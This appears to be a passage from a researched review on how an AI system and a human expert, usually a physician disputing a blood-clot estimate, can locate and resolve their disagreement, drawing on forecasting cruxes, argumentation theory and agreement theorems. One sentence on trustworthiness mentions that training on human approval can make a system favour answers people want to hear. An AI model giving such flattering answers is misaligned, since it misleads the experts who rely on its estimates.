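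|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, so the reduction may be nearer to one point. The gap would shrink only if the testers found nothing, because Yael would then worry less. If they found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise by far more than Blake's, widening the gap.

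Some questions were likely to widen the disagreement. One asked whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would halve their own estimates of the risk. A "yes" would have lowered the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 6% and left the median sceptic's unchanged. But a "yes" was unlikely, and a "no" would have made the concerned side slightly more worried, so on average the answer would widen the gap. Several popular topics of debate, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030, had no value to the median person on either side.

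The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned group. A physician might likewise respond most to a respected colleague's opinion. It makes sense to ask who that colleague is, but the opinion adds evidence only if the colleague has examined the case independently.

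By the end of the eight weeks, the medians had moved to 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public rather than anything they heard in the project. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier tournament. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not change the estimates of either specialists or superforecasters much.

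The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question will help much, because otherwise they would already disagree less. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule. The physician and the system disagree a lot because nobody has looked at the leg yet. The forecasters, by contrast, were arguing about 2100 using questions that resolve by 2030, and could not order a test as a physician can. They also gave no forecasts for combinations of answers, so several cruxes together might have narrowed the disagreement more than any single one.

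Waiting for forecasting questions to resolve may not show who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk persuasion tournament* covers 38 short-term tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated progress in AI.

The project did help locate the disagreement. When asked about a wider range of disasters from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%, so much of their dispute was about how soon a disaster would happen and how severe it would be. A system that fails to find a crux can still discover, by asking a slightly different question, that it and the expert nearly agree on the answer.

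Scientists who design joint experiments with their opponents report somewhat more change in beliefs. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that they now knew when each side's theory held.

### Measuring what the expert has not used

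Past decisions can show what information an expert tends to miss, without any questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, start from the idea that if people use a piece of information, their decisions should vary with it. Their measure compares two imaginary decision-makers who make perfect use of whatever they see. One sees only the expert's decision in each case, and the other also sees a further signal, V:

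value of V beyond the expert's decision = R(decision and V) − R(decision)

Here R is the average payoff that a perfect Bayesian decision-maker would earn with that information.

Suppose the payoff depends on a forecast's squared error, and a physician gave each of 200 past patients a 20% chance of a clot. If 40 of them had clots, the best forecast from the physician's figure alone is 20% for everybody, with an average squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose also that 50 of these patients had low oxygen in the ambulance, and that 30 of those 50 had clots, compared with 10 of the other 150. Someone who also knew the oxygen readings would forecast 60% for the 50 patients and about 7% for the rest, which cuts the average squared error by a third, to 0.107. The physician has been missing this information. If instead 20% of the patients had clots whether or not their pulse was fast, knowing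 the pulse would not improve the forecast, probably because the physician had already allowed for it.

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggested directing people's attention to signals that would add little to the AI's predictions but a lot to human decisions, because the AI has already used them and the people haven't. Guo and colleagues later built an explanation tool on this idea. It adapts SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Their version divides up the prediction's value to someone who already has the human's judgement, and highlights the inputs that contribute most of that value.

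Guo and colleagues tested it on 421 people who guessed the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. Two of the six facts about each house, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, were labelled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and shown on altered scales, so people could make little use of them. One model used all six facts and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the six-fact model's inputs so that the two models would be about equally accurate.

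The six-fact model reduced people's average error by 6.24 percentage points and the four-fact model by 5.96. The explanations made a larger difference, but pointing out what an AI adds seems to help only if it adds something. With the six-fact model, error fell by 6.94 points when people saw the new highlights alongside ordinary SHAP figures, by 5.88 with SHAP figures alone, and by 5.96 with no explanation. With the four-fact model, error fell by only 5.31 points when people saw the highlights, less than that model's average across all displays.

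Guo and colleagues deliberately built the missing information into this experiment, which they describe as a proof of concept. A real specialist rarely faces facts as opaque as "Feature X". Their reanalysis of a study on detecting faked videos is closer to ordinary use. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. That rose to only about 30% when people saw the AI's predictions, so they left much of the AI's information unused. For chest X-rays, AI models provided information missing from radiologists' reports, and the reports provided information missing from every model's predictions.

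The measure gives an upper limit on what a person could gain from a signal. As *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, people may misread a signal or give it the wrong weight, so their performance can improve by less than the signal's value. The calculation also needs many past decisions with known outcomes. If those decisions come from a whole department, they show what its physicians tend to miss, which may not be what the physician who disagrees is missing.

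A yes-or-no decision can hide information that the expert used. A physician might notice low oxygen, raise their estimate from 5% to 15%, and still decide not to order a scan. The record would look the same if they had never seen the reading. Before presenting the oxygen level as something the physician missed, the system should ask whether they already took it into account.

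## Putting the case as an argument

Suppose the system has found two facts, the low oxygen reading from the ambulance and a swollen calf, that could change the physician's mind about the blood clot. The physician might accept both and still not see why they make a clot likely, or might see why but know of an exception. Argumentation theory is the study of how facts support a conclusion and where someone can object.

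### The parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts.

| Part | What it is | In the clot case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The patient has a clot in the lung |
| Data | Facts about this case | Oxygen was low in the ambulance |
| Warrant | The general rule that links the data to the claim | Low oxygen is four times as common in patients with a clot as in patients without one |
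| Backing | Support for the warrant | The hospital's records of past patients |
| Qualifier | How firmly the claim follows | "Probably", or 80% |
| Rebuttal | Exceptions | Unless cold fingers made the sensor misread |

A physician who doubts the data needs to see the chart, and one who doubts the warrant needs to see a study. The 80% estimate is hard to fit into this layout because no single fact is enough to support it. With starting odds of 1 to 4, low oxygen alone would raise the estimate only to 50%. An argument for 80% needs the base rate and several facts, each with its own warrant.

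People seldom state all six parts. In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) examined 12 excerpts from Norwegian medical consultations, a Swedish medical textbook and American operating theatres. Speakers usually gave either the data or the warrant and left the listener to supply the other. One doctor wanted a chest X-ray because the patient's blood oxygen was a bit lower than expected. The patient asked for the figure, and the doctor said it was 93% and that he would expect at least 95%. The patient then asked for the warrant by asking what low oxygen could be a sign of.

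Leaving out the warrant is harmless if the expert supplies the right one. Berman also showed four orthopaedic surgeons a tool that predicts the results of spinal surgery. It lists facts about the patient, such as "relatively mild back pain", and displays the general rules on request. The model could only represent satisfaction as steadily rising or falling with age, and one surgeon asked whether the relationship was actually a curve. When Berman fitted a curve to the data, satisfaction peaked at about 35, although it was only slightly lower at younger ages. The surgeon would have had little chance of noticing the problem if the tool had only mentioned the patient's age.

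Listeners can also go along with an argument while doubting its data. In another of Berman's studies, one participant told another what an AI had concluded about the listener's personality from their taste in music. One listener heard that the AI had scored them low on openness because they didn't like loud, high-energy music. They replied that none of the music they had heard seemed loud or high-energy, then wrote "but ok, I see". It would be a mistake for a system to record this reply as agreement.

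### What kind of conversation this is

The philosopher Douglas Walton classified dialogues by how they start and what they are for. In a persuasion dialogue, people with conflicting opinions try to convince each other. In an inquiry, they try to establish what is true. In information-seeking, one person asks for what another knows. In deliberation, people try to decide what to do, and in negotiation, they try to divide something that both sides want. In a quarrel, each side mainly wants to win.

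A disagreement about a clot can involve several of these kinds of dialogue. The physician seeks information by asking for the ambulance record, and the two sides deliberate when they discuss whether to order a scan. If the scan is quick and safe, a 20% chance of a clot may be enough to justify it, so they can agree to order it without agreeing on the probability. But they shouldn't negotiate the probability, because meeting halfway at 50% gives them no reason to think that half of such patients have clots.

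Specialists also change the subject of an argument partway through. In one of Berman's operating-theatre excerpts, two anaesthetists disagree about whether to pass a breathing tube through the patient's nose or mouth. The senior one says that going through the mouth requires much more sedation. The junior one disputes this warrant, having done it many times without any sedation. The senior one then mentions the patient's big airway, which favours the mouth, and the junior one adds that the man is large and has very small nostrils. Berman suggests that a system should likewise be able to confirm evidence against its own prediction when a user raises it.

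The designers of a dialogue also have to choose its goal. In Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues' *Dialectical reconciliation via structured argumentative dialogues*, the program and the user exchange arguments until the user understands the program's decision. This goal is closer to information-seeking than to persuasion, since a physician can fully understand the case for an 80% estimate and still think it is wrong.

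### Questions to ask of an expert, or a machine

Defending an estimate of 80% on the grounds that the system has expertise in clots is an appeal to expert opinion. Walton treated this as one of many argument schemes, common patterns of reasoning that support a conclusion provisionally. Under this scheme, it is reasonable to accept an expert's claim about their own field until somebody raises a question that has no good answer. Walton listed six questions to raise, all of which apply to a machine.

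1. *How credible is the source as an expert?* For a system, the best evidence is its record in past cases where it and physicians disagreed.
2. *Is the claim within its field?* A system trained only on patients whom doctors had sent for a scan may be outside its field with everyone else.
3. *What exactly did it assert?* The 80% may refer to any clot within a month, or may be a score that was never meant as a probability.
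4. *Is it trustworthy?* A system can't take a bribe, but its developer may profit from extra scans, and training on human approval can favour answers that people like to hear.
5. *Do other experts agree?* A second system trained on the same records adds little.
6. *What evidence supports the assertion?* The answer should be an argument of the kind Toulmin described.

The physician is also an expert, so the same scheme supports the 20% estimate. Each appeal is open to challenge under the fifth question because the other expert disagrees. The dispute then depends mostly on the track records and the evidence, as it should.

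### How strong an argument is

The scheme doesn't show how much a poor answer to one of these questions should matter. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford proposed measuring an argument's strength by how far its reasons should change belief in the conclusion under Bayes' rule. They applied this to arguments that textbooks list as fallacies, including the argument from ignorance. For example, "Many careful trials have found no sign that this drug is harmful, so it is safe" can be a good argument, even though its form is similar to that of a bad one, "Nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist, so they exist."

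The argument "Nobody saw a clot, so there isn't one" can also be strong or weak, depending on the test. Suppose a CT scan detects 90% of clots and a chest X-ray only 10%, and each wrongly suggests a clot in 5% of patients without one. The likelihood ratio of a clear result is then 10/95 (about 0.11) for the CT scan and 90/95 (about 0.95) for the X-ray. If the system's estimate was 80%, a clear CT scan would lower it to about 30%, and a clear X-ray to about 79%.

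An appeal to the system works the same way. Suppose it flags 90% of patients with clots and 20% of those without, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4.5. The physician then learns there is a one-in-three chance that the laboratory mixed up the blood samples. If it did, the system would flag 40% of patients whether or not they had clots. This possibility lowers the ratio to 2.75, which weakens the argument but doesn't destroy it. That is hard to express if the only options are to accept or reject an answer.

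The Bayesian account also distinguishes objections that discredit evidence for a conclusion from objections that offer evidence against it. If the patient's fingers were cold, the oxygen reading may be worthless, in which case its likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate only returns to what it would have been without the reading. A normal ultrasound of the leg is evidence against a clot, so it can bring the estimate below that point.

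But the calculation needs numbers that often nobody has. It also doesn't show what to ask or who has to answer. A physician who asks whether the system has ever been used on patients like this one has raised a serious problem, even if nobody can say whether it should change the odds by a factor of two or ten. Schemes are better than Bayes' rule for finding objections like this but worse for weighing them, since an argument can still be weak after all six of Walton's questions have been answered satisfactorily.

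### Graphs of supporting and attacking arguments

Computer scientists represent a debate as a graph, with arrows showing which arguments support or attack which others. Each argument starts with a weight between 0 and 1, and a program adjusts it according to the arguments that bear on it. One common rule, DF-QuAD, first combines the supporting arguments. Two with strengths *a* and *b* have a combined strength of

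1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

and it combines the attacking arguments in the same way. If the total support S is greater than the total attack A, an argument with initial weight *w* gets

strength = *w* + (1 − *w*)(S − A)

and otherwise it gets *w* − *w*(A − S).

Suppose the claim that there is a clot starts at 0.5. The swollen calf supports it with a strength of 0.8, which raises the claim to 0.9. The physician objects that the swelling comes from an old injury. This objection has a strength of 0.75 and attacks the calf argument, reducing it to 0.2, so the claim falls to 0.6. The physician then adds that the patient takes an anticoagulant, which attacks the claim directly with a strength of 0.6 and lowers it to 0.3.

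These strengths are not probabilities. In a medical example, *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives every argument a starting weight of 0.5 and calculates scores of 0.40 each for antiviral drugs and antibiotics and 0.31 for a bronchodilator. It uses the scores only to rank the options. That may be enough for choosing a treatment, but it can't settle whether the chance of a clot is 20% or 80%. An expert also can't check a weight of 0.6 against past cases, as they could a probability of 60%, because the weight doesn't predict how often something will happen.

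Yin and colleagues also propose principles that a ranking should satisfy. One is that adding supporting evidence should never lower a hypothesis's rank. This can fail when findings interact. Suppose sharp chest pain and fever each occur in 35% of patients with a clot and 15% of patients without one, so either finding alone favours a clot. If both occur together in 5% of patients with a clot and 10% of those without, perhaps because many of the patients without a clot have pneumonia, then having both halves the odds of a clot. A graph that treats the findings as separate supporting arguments would wrongly count the pair as stronger evidence for a clot.

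A graph's main advantage for an expert is that it is easy to contest. The physician can add the old injury, connect it to the swollen calf, and see what changes. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, propose that a language model draft the arguments, each with a pointer to the passage it came from, and that a separate program calculate the result. A false argument in the graph would still produce a false conclusion. They also ask whether checking and correcting the arguments would take a specialist longer than working alone.

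### Taking turns to reveal arguments

The physician and the system start with different graphs. *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) presents a method for this situation. The machine and the human each have a private graph, and they share a public one that at first contains only the disputed claim. They take turns adding arguments to the public graph, and each can take the other's arguments into account. The exchange can end in agreement, or with both sides out of arguments and still disagreeing.

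With the weights above, a system whose only evidence is the swollen calf gives the claim a probability of 0.9. A physician who knows about the anticoagulant and the old injury, but hasn't noticed the swelling, gives it 0.2. When the physician learns of the swelling from the system, the physician's estimate rises only to 0.3, because the old injury accounts for most of the swelling. When the physician tells the system about the injury and the anticoagulant, the system's estimate also falls to 0.3, which resolves the conflict with nearly all the change in the system's estimate.

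Rago and colleagues tested different strategies in simulations. Some simulated humans had cognitive biases, and some simulated machines chose an argument by considering its likely effect. The strongest argument was not always the most effective. The clot example shows one way this can happen. If the system had instead revealed the oxygen reading, which has a strength of only 0.5, the physician would have had no objection and would have moved from 0.2 to 0.45, further than the stronger argument about the calf moved them.

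The simulated humans changed their minds according to rules the researchers wrote, so the results don't show how a real specialist would respond. Two sides can also resolve a conflict by agreeing on a wrong answer.

### Arguing from precedent

Lawyers often argue from past cases instead of general rules. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2025), in *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge*, use this approach to justify a classifier's predictions without looking inside the classifier. Their running example is predicting whether an incident was terrorism. The program acts as both proponent and opponent of the prediction, much as in proposals for two AIs to argue before a human judge.

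Suppose the classifier labels a new incident with ten casualties and a sophisticated weapon as terrorism. The proponent cites an earlier act of terrorism with five casualties and a simple weapon. This precedent would settle the matter if every difference made the new case a stronger example of terrorism. But in this example sophisticated weapons are associated with other kinds of attack, so the opponent points out the difference in weapons. The proponent replies that the higher number of casualties makes up for it.

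That reply relies on an expert rule that casualties matter more than the weapon, and experts can attach conditions to it. In the example, the rule applies only when there are at least four casualties. An expert might add an exception for extremely sophisticated weapons, and then an exception to that exception for 30 or more casualties. The program accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if other accepted arguments defeat every argument that attacks it. An expert who disagrees can therefore point to the exact rule that is wrong, or add a missing exception.

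Experts seldom have such rules written down, so Peters and colleagues also tried extracting them from data. They trained a classifier on the Global Terrorism Database to predict whether an attack was a suicide attack, and used a second program to learn 56 simple rules. They then measured which facts mattered most to the classifier in the cases each rule covered. For one group of bombings, the number of terrorists killed and the year together outweighed the number of people wounded and the ransom paid. This result describes what the classifier relies on, so it can't independently support the classifier's predictions. An expert would have to confirm it first, and Peters and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could realistically inspect every relation the method generates.

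A more basic problem is that the proponent can always claim that a difference needs no compensation, so the program can justify any prediction, including a wrong one. Peters and colleagues call this move unsatisfactory but necessary. If the program would produce a justification whether or not the prediction was right, the fact that it produced one is no evidence for the prediction. The expert should check whether the justification relies on this move, and treat it as a sign that the program has no further argument to offer.

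### Evidence that is missing or points the other way

A specialist who is shown only favourable findings will wonder about the unfavourable ones. Biran and McKeown wrote a program that mentions evidence for a prediction, evidence against it, and expected evidence that is missing. It works with linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a learned number and add up the results. The program compares an input's effect in this case with its usual effect when the classifier makes the same prediction.

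| | Supports the prediction here | Little effect here | Counts against it here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually supports it | Normal evidence | Missing evidence | Contrarian counter-evidence |
| Usually has little effect | Exceptional evidence | Negligible | Exceptional counter-evidence |
| Usually counts against it | Contrarian evidence | Missing counter-evidence | Normal counter-evidence |

The program leaves out negligible inputs and describes the rest in sentences. If most patients with a predicted clot have a swollen calf and this patient doesn't, the swelling is missing evidence. It is worth mentioning because its absence counts against a clot, just as a normal oxygen level does.

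Biran and McKeown tested the program on 33 crowdworkers with no special experience in investing or machine learning. The workers saw a classifier's predictions about whether 487 anonymised stocks would rise or fall over ten business days in July 2016, and decided whether to buy or avoid each one. They gave 1,948 answers under four conditions, and the two who made the most virtual money won bonuses.

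| | Prediction only | With a chart | With text | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 23.9% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 85.2% | 81.9% | 84.0% | 81.3% |
| Share of purchased stocks that rose | 56.6% | 63.2% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

Justifications improved people's decisions, and the difference between no justification and each of the other conditions was statistically significant. But even the best group was right less than a third of the time, whereas tossing a coin would have been right about half the time. The figures imply that about 79% of the stocks rose, so buying all of them would have been right about that often. People mostly followed the classifier, which had scored 58.5% in an earlier test, but the figures imply that it was right about at most 39% of these stocks.

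The justifications therefore helped people reject some bad predictions. But people who saw both the text and the chart still agreed with the classifier 81% of the time, and were more satisfied with the information than people who saw neither. All the stocks came from the same two weeks of a rising market, so the 1,948 answers are much weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated cases would be. The crowdworkers also had little knowledge of their own with which to judge the classifier's predictions. The experiment can't show whether a professional investor would have noticed that the classifier was too pessimistic, or would have ignored the justifications altogether.

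### Arguing for one answer or laying out the evidence

Every argument so far has been for or against a particular answer. In 2023 Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which the person chooses which hypotheses to consider and the system gives the evidence for and against each, without recommending any. This is meant to keep people from accepting a recommendation too readily or dismissing it without considering it.

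Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this on 302 members of the public, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for all three price ranges, also without the prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

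| | Prediction and evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Gave a different answer when the AI was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The third group had the best Brier score, which is the average squared error of people's stated probabilities, and took no longer than the others. But the AI was wrong unusually often in this test. If people kept following and rejecting it at the same rates, showing evidence for every option would cause fewer of these two kinds of mistake than giving a recommendation only if the AI was wrong more than about 24% of the time. People also had no protection against misleading evidence. For one house, the evidence pointed to a medium price and everybody chose it, but the right answer was high.

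In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was about the same in every group. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence had about the same threshold as people with no AI. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but recommendations lowered their thresholds just as much.

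A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse. People without an AI were very cautious in this experiment and tended to miss themes that were there. If missing a clot is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, a physician who is too cautious about diagnosing clots should lower their threshold. Exploring the evidence took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI also takes more mental effort, and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

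For a yes-or-no question, the two approaches differ less than they seem to. The weight of evidence against a clot is the weight of evidence for one with the sign reversed, so a complete argument for 80% contains everything in an argument for 20%. Separate hypotheses become useful when the physician has another diagnosis in mind. Low oxygen may be four times as common in patients with a clot as in everybody else, but just as common in patients with pneumonia. It would then support a clot in general but give a physician who suspects pneumonia no reason to prefer a clot. Hiding the 80% also makes little sense when the physician already knows it and disagrees, but the system can still show the evidence for both diagnoses before defending its number.

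### Words and numbers

The doctors in Berman's excerpts often gave exact figures to each other and used vaguer words with patients. One anaesthetist heard that a patient's blood pressure was 177 and asked for more painkiller, though nobody said 177 was high. The patient who needed a chest X-ray learned the oxygen figure only by asking. Words like "low" and "normal" help a listener because they suggest the warrant. A specialist can usually supply the warrant and would rather have the number.

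Words are riskier when they describe the size of a probability. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The physician and the system could likewise use the same phrase for different estimates and not discover that they disagreed. Biran and McKeown deliberately used few numbers in their text, which may suit beginners, but a phrase like "typical evidence in support of the prediction" can't help someone who already accepts that low oxygen is evidence of a clot and doubts only that it quadruples the odds.

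Berman also points out that a description of a finding can sound like a description of its importance. If the system mentions a "very fast" pulse and "slightly low" oxygen, the pulse sounds like the stronger evidence, but the low oxygen could have a likelihood ratio of 4 and the fast pulse only 2. It is safer to give the reading and its weight separately, for example by saying that the patient's oxygen was 91% and that readings that low are four times as common in patients with a clot as in patients without one.

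## Deciding who should move, and how far

The two estimates may still differ after the physician has heard and answered the system's case. A 1976 theorem implies that two perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs will end up agreeing if they openly exchange estimates. Real physicians and systems don't fully meet these conditions, but the theorem shows that a lasting disagreement must come from different starting beliefs, imperfect reasoning, or an incomplete exchange.

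### Why rational people can't agree to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probability estimates for an event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Having the same prior means that they assigned the same probabilities before either saw any evidence. The estimates are common knowledge when both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

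To see why, suppose that the physician's 20% and the system's 80% were common knowledge, and consider all the patients consistent with that common knowledge. The physician's information divides this set into groups that the physician can tell apart. The physician's estimate must be 20% in every group, or the figure wouldn't be common knowledge, so 20% of the whole set have clots. The system's information divides the same set into different groups, each with a rate of 80%, so 80% of the whole set have clots, which is a contradiction. The argument needs a common prior because otherwise the two sides could assign different rates to the same set.

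Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. Two people each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. They then put the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3 respectively. When they exchange these figures, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2.

Deciding who should move, and how far, is harder if neither person knows how many tosses the other made, because the same estimate can come from different amounts of evidence. Three heads and a tail, for example, also give an estimate of 2/3. A physician who reads "80%" on the screen of an unfamiliar system likewise can't tell how much evidence is behind it.

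### Agreement from numbers alone

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how two such people reach agreement. They take turns stating their estimates, and each updates on what the other's estimate reveals. If each can distinguish only finitely many situations, they agree after finitely many turns.

Suppose a patient is equally likely to be any of nine types, and only types 3 and 4 have a clot. The system's data show whether the patient is type 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The physician's examination shows whether the patient is type 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The system and the physician each know how the other's information divides the types, but not which group the other has found. The patient is in fact type 1.

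| Turn | Estimate | Why | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System | 1/3 | One of types 1–3 has a clot | The patient isn't one of types 7–9, for which the system would have given 0 |
| 2. Physician | 1/2 | Two of types 1–4 have a clot | The patient is one of types 1–4, because the physician would otherwise have said 0 |
| 3. System | 1/3 | Types 1–3 are still possible | The patient isn't type 4, because a system that had found 4–6 would now be certain of a clot |
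| 4. Physician | 1/3 | Only types 1–3 are left | Nothing new |

The physician changed their estimate because the system repeated its own. The physician and the system also reached the same result as if they had told each other their groups, since only types 1–3 fit both groups.

A long stalemate can be rational too. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that, for any number of turns, two rational people could repeat conflicting estimates until the last turn and then agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved a stronger result: almost any finite list of alternating estimates could come from two perfectly rational people. The exception is a list in which one side gives 0% or 100% and the other doesn't immediately agree. So nobody can tell from the numbers alone that a physician who stays at 20% through ten replies is being unreasonable.

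Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long such conversations take. To bring two estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to exchange a number of messages on the order of

1 ÷ (δ × ε²)

however much each side knows. The reason is that disagreement gets used up. If the estimates still differ by at least ε in a fraction δ of cases, the next update reduces the expected squared error by at least δ × ε². Squared error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so this can happen at most 1 ÷ (δ × ε²) times. For agreement within ten percentage points in 90% of cases, that is about 1,000 messages. Many conversations would finish far sooner, as the coin-tossers' did, but no physician would accept the worst case.

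Aaronson concluded that the length of the conversation mostly doesn't explain why honest people disagree, though he had expected it to. He also describes a consequence, due to Hanson, that is very unlike ordinary argument. Someone who has just told a rational partner with the same prior that the chance is 90% should expect the partner's next estimate to be 90% on average, even if the partner had previously said 5%. The estimate may be 85% or 95%, but the speaker can't predict whether it will be above or below 90%.

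### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose a laboratory reports a decisive test for clots as "code 1" or "code 2". The system has the code, but only the physician knows which code this laboratory uses for a positive result. If both meanings and both results are equally likely, the system and the physician each estimate a 50% chance of a clot. They agree and learn nothing from each other's estimates, although they could be certain if they shared the code and its meaning.

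*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an abstract version of this example and a condition that rules it out. The two sides' information must be substitutes, meaning that what one side knows is worth less to somebody who already has the other side's information. The paper measures the worth of information by how much it reduces the expected squared error. Two blood tests that react to the same protein are an example of substitutes. The laboratory code is the opposite, because it is worthless without the physician's knowledge and decisive with it. If the condition holds at every stage of the conversation, two people who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling all their information.

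Frongillo and colleagues extend this to other measures of error. Squared error hardly distinguishes a chance of one in ten billion from a chance of one in a hundred, but for a catastrophic event the disagreement is very large.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that it is mathematically rare for an exchange of estimates to leave private information hidden, because almost any small change to the probabilities lets each person infer what the other knows. A LessWrong review with the same title as their 1982 paper, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, illustrates this with dice. Two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that their results match. Both say one in six whatever they rolled. If the dice are slightly loaded, so that each face has a different probability between 16.4% and 17.0%, each person can infer the other's roll from the estimate. This doesn't help much in a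 hospital, where nobody can infer a diagnosis from the third digit of a physician's estimate, so exchanging the findings as well as the estimates is much safer.

Agreement about what to do can be just as misleading. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct cases in which two parties immediately agree on the best action and do badly, although a short exchange of the right information would have led to a good decision. Talking until nothing more could change their agreement can take longer than sharing all their information. The researchers propose that a program work out a small number of categories in advance, and that each side report only which categories its observations fall into. The exchange would then be more like filling in a well-designed form than debating a percentage. However, the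 program needs to know how the two sides' observations are related, which is a demanding requirement in medicine.

### Replacing perfect rationality with a record

In the nine-type example, the physician could interpret "1/3" only by knowing what estimate the system would have given for every other type of patient. Nobody knows that about a neural network, but people can learn how often patients have clots when the network gives a particular estimate.

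*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on this for a doctor and a predictive model. The model gives a prediction, the doctor either agrees or replies with another figure, and they continue until their estimates are close enough. Each side's estimates must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. For example, among all patients for whom the doctor has just said 20% and the model answers 65%, about 65% should turn out to have clots. The same must hold for every other pair of figures and for the doctor's replies.

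In the earlier record of 200 disputed cases, 65% of the patients had clots. When the same pair of figures comes up again, the system should therefore answer 65%, even if it doesn't know why the physician said 20%.

If both sides meet the condition over a long enough run of cases, they agree to within ε in all but a fraction δ of cases, after at most 1 ÷ (δ × ε²) rounds. That matches Aaronson's bound without requiring either side to be perfectly rational. The final estimates are also more accurate than either side's starting estimates. A perfect Bayesian with a correct prior meets the condition automatically, and an efficient procedure can convert any model into one that approximately meets its side of the condition. In another version, the physician only names an action, such as ordering a scan, and the bound falls to 1 ÷ (δ × ε). With δ and ε both at 10%, as before, that is 100 rounds instead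 of 1,000.

No procedure can make the physician calibrated, though. The method also needs many cases with known outcomes, and it guarantees accuracy only across those cases, not for an individual patient.

In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked when exchanging predictions also pools the information behind them. Their condition is that whenever a model with both sides' information could beat a constant guess, at least one side alone could also beat that guess, even if only slightly. The laboratory code does not meet this condition. Where the condition holds, exchanging predictions is enough to match the best model of a chosen kind that has both sides' information. They also proved that two perfect Bayesians who agree are always at least as accurate as the best linear formula using both sides' information. The laboratory example is consistent with this result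 because no linear formula can do better than 50% there.

*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) studies learners who each fit a model once and pass their predictions through a network, with no repeated discussion. This arrangement is closer to how a patient's notes are passed from one specialist to the next.

### Starting from different beliefs

Aumann's theorem still holds approximately when there are small gaps in common knowledge. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) proves that if two people's estimates are nearly common knowledge, the estimates can differ only by a limited amount. The results also cover conversations in which messages are sometimes garbled.

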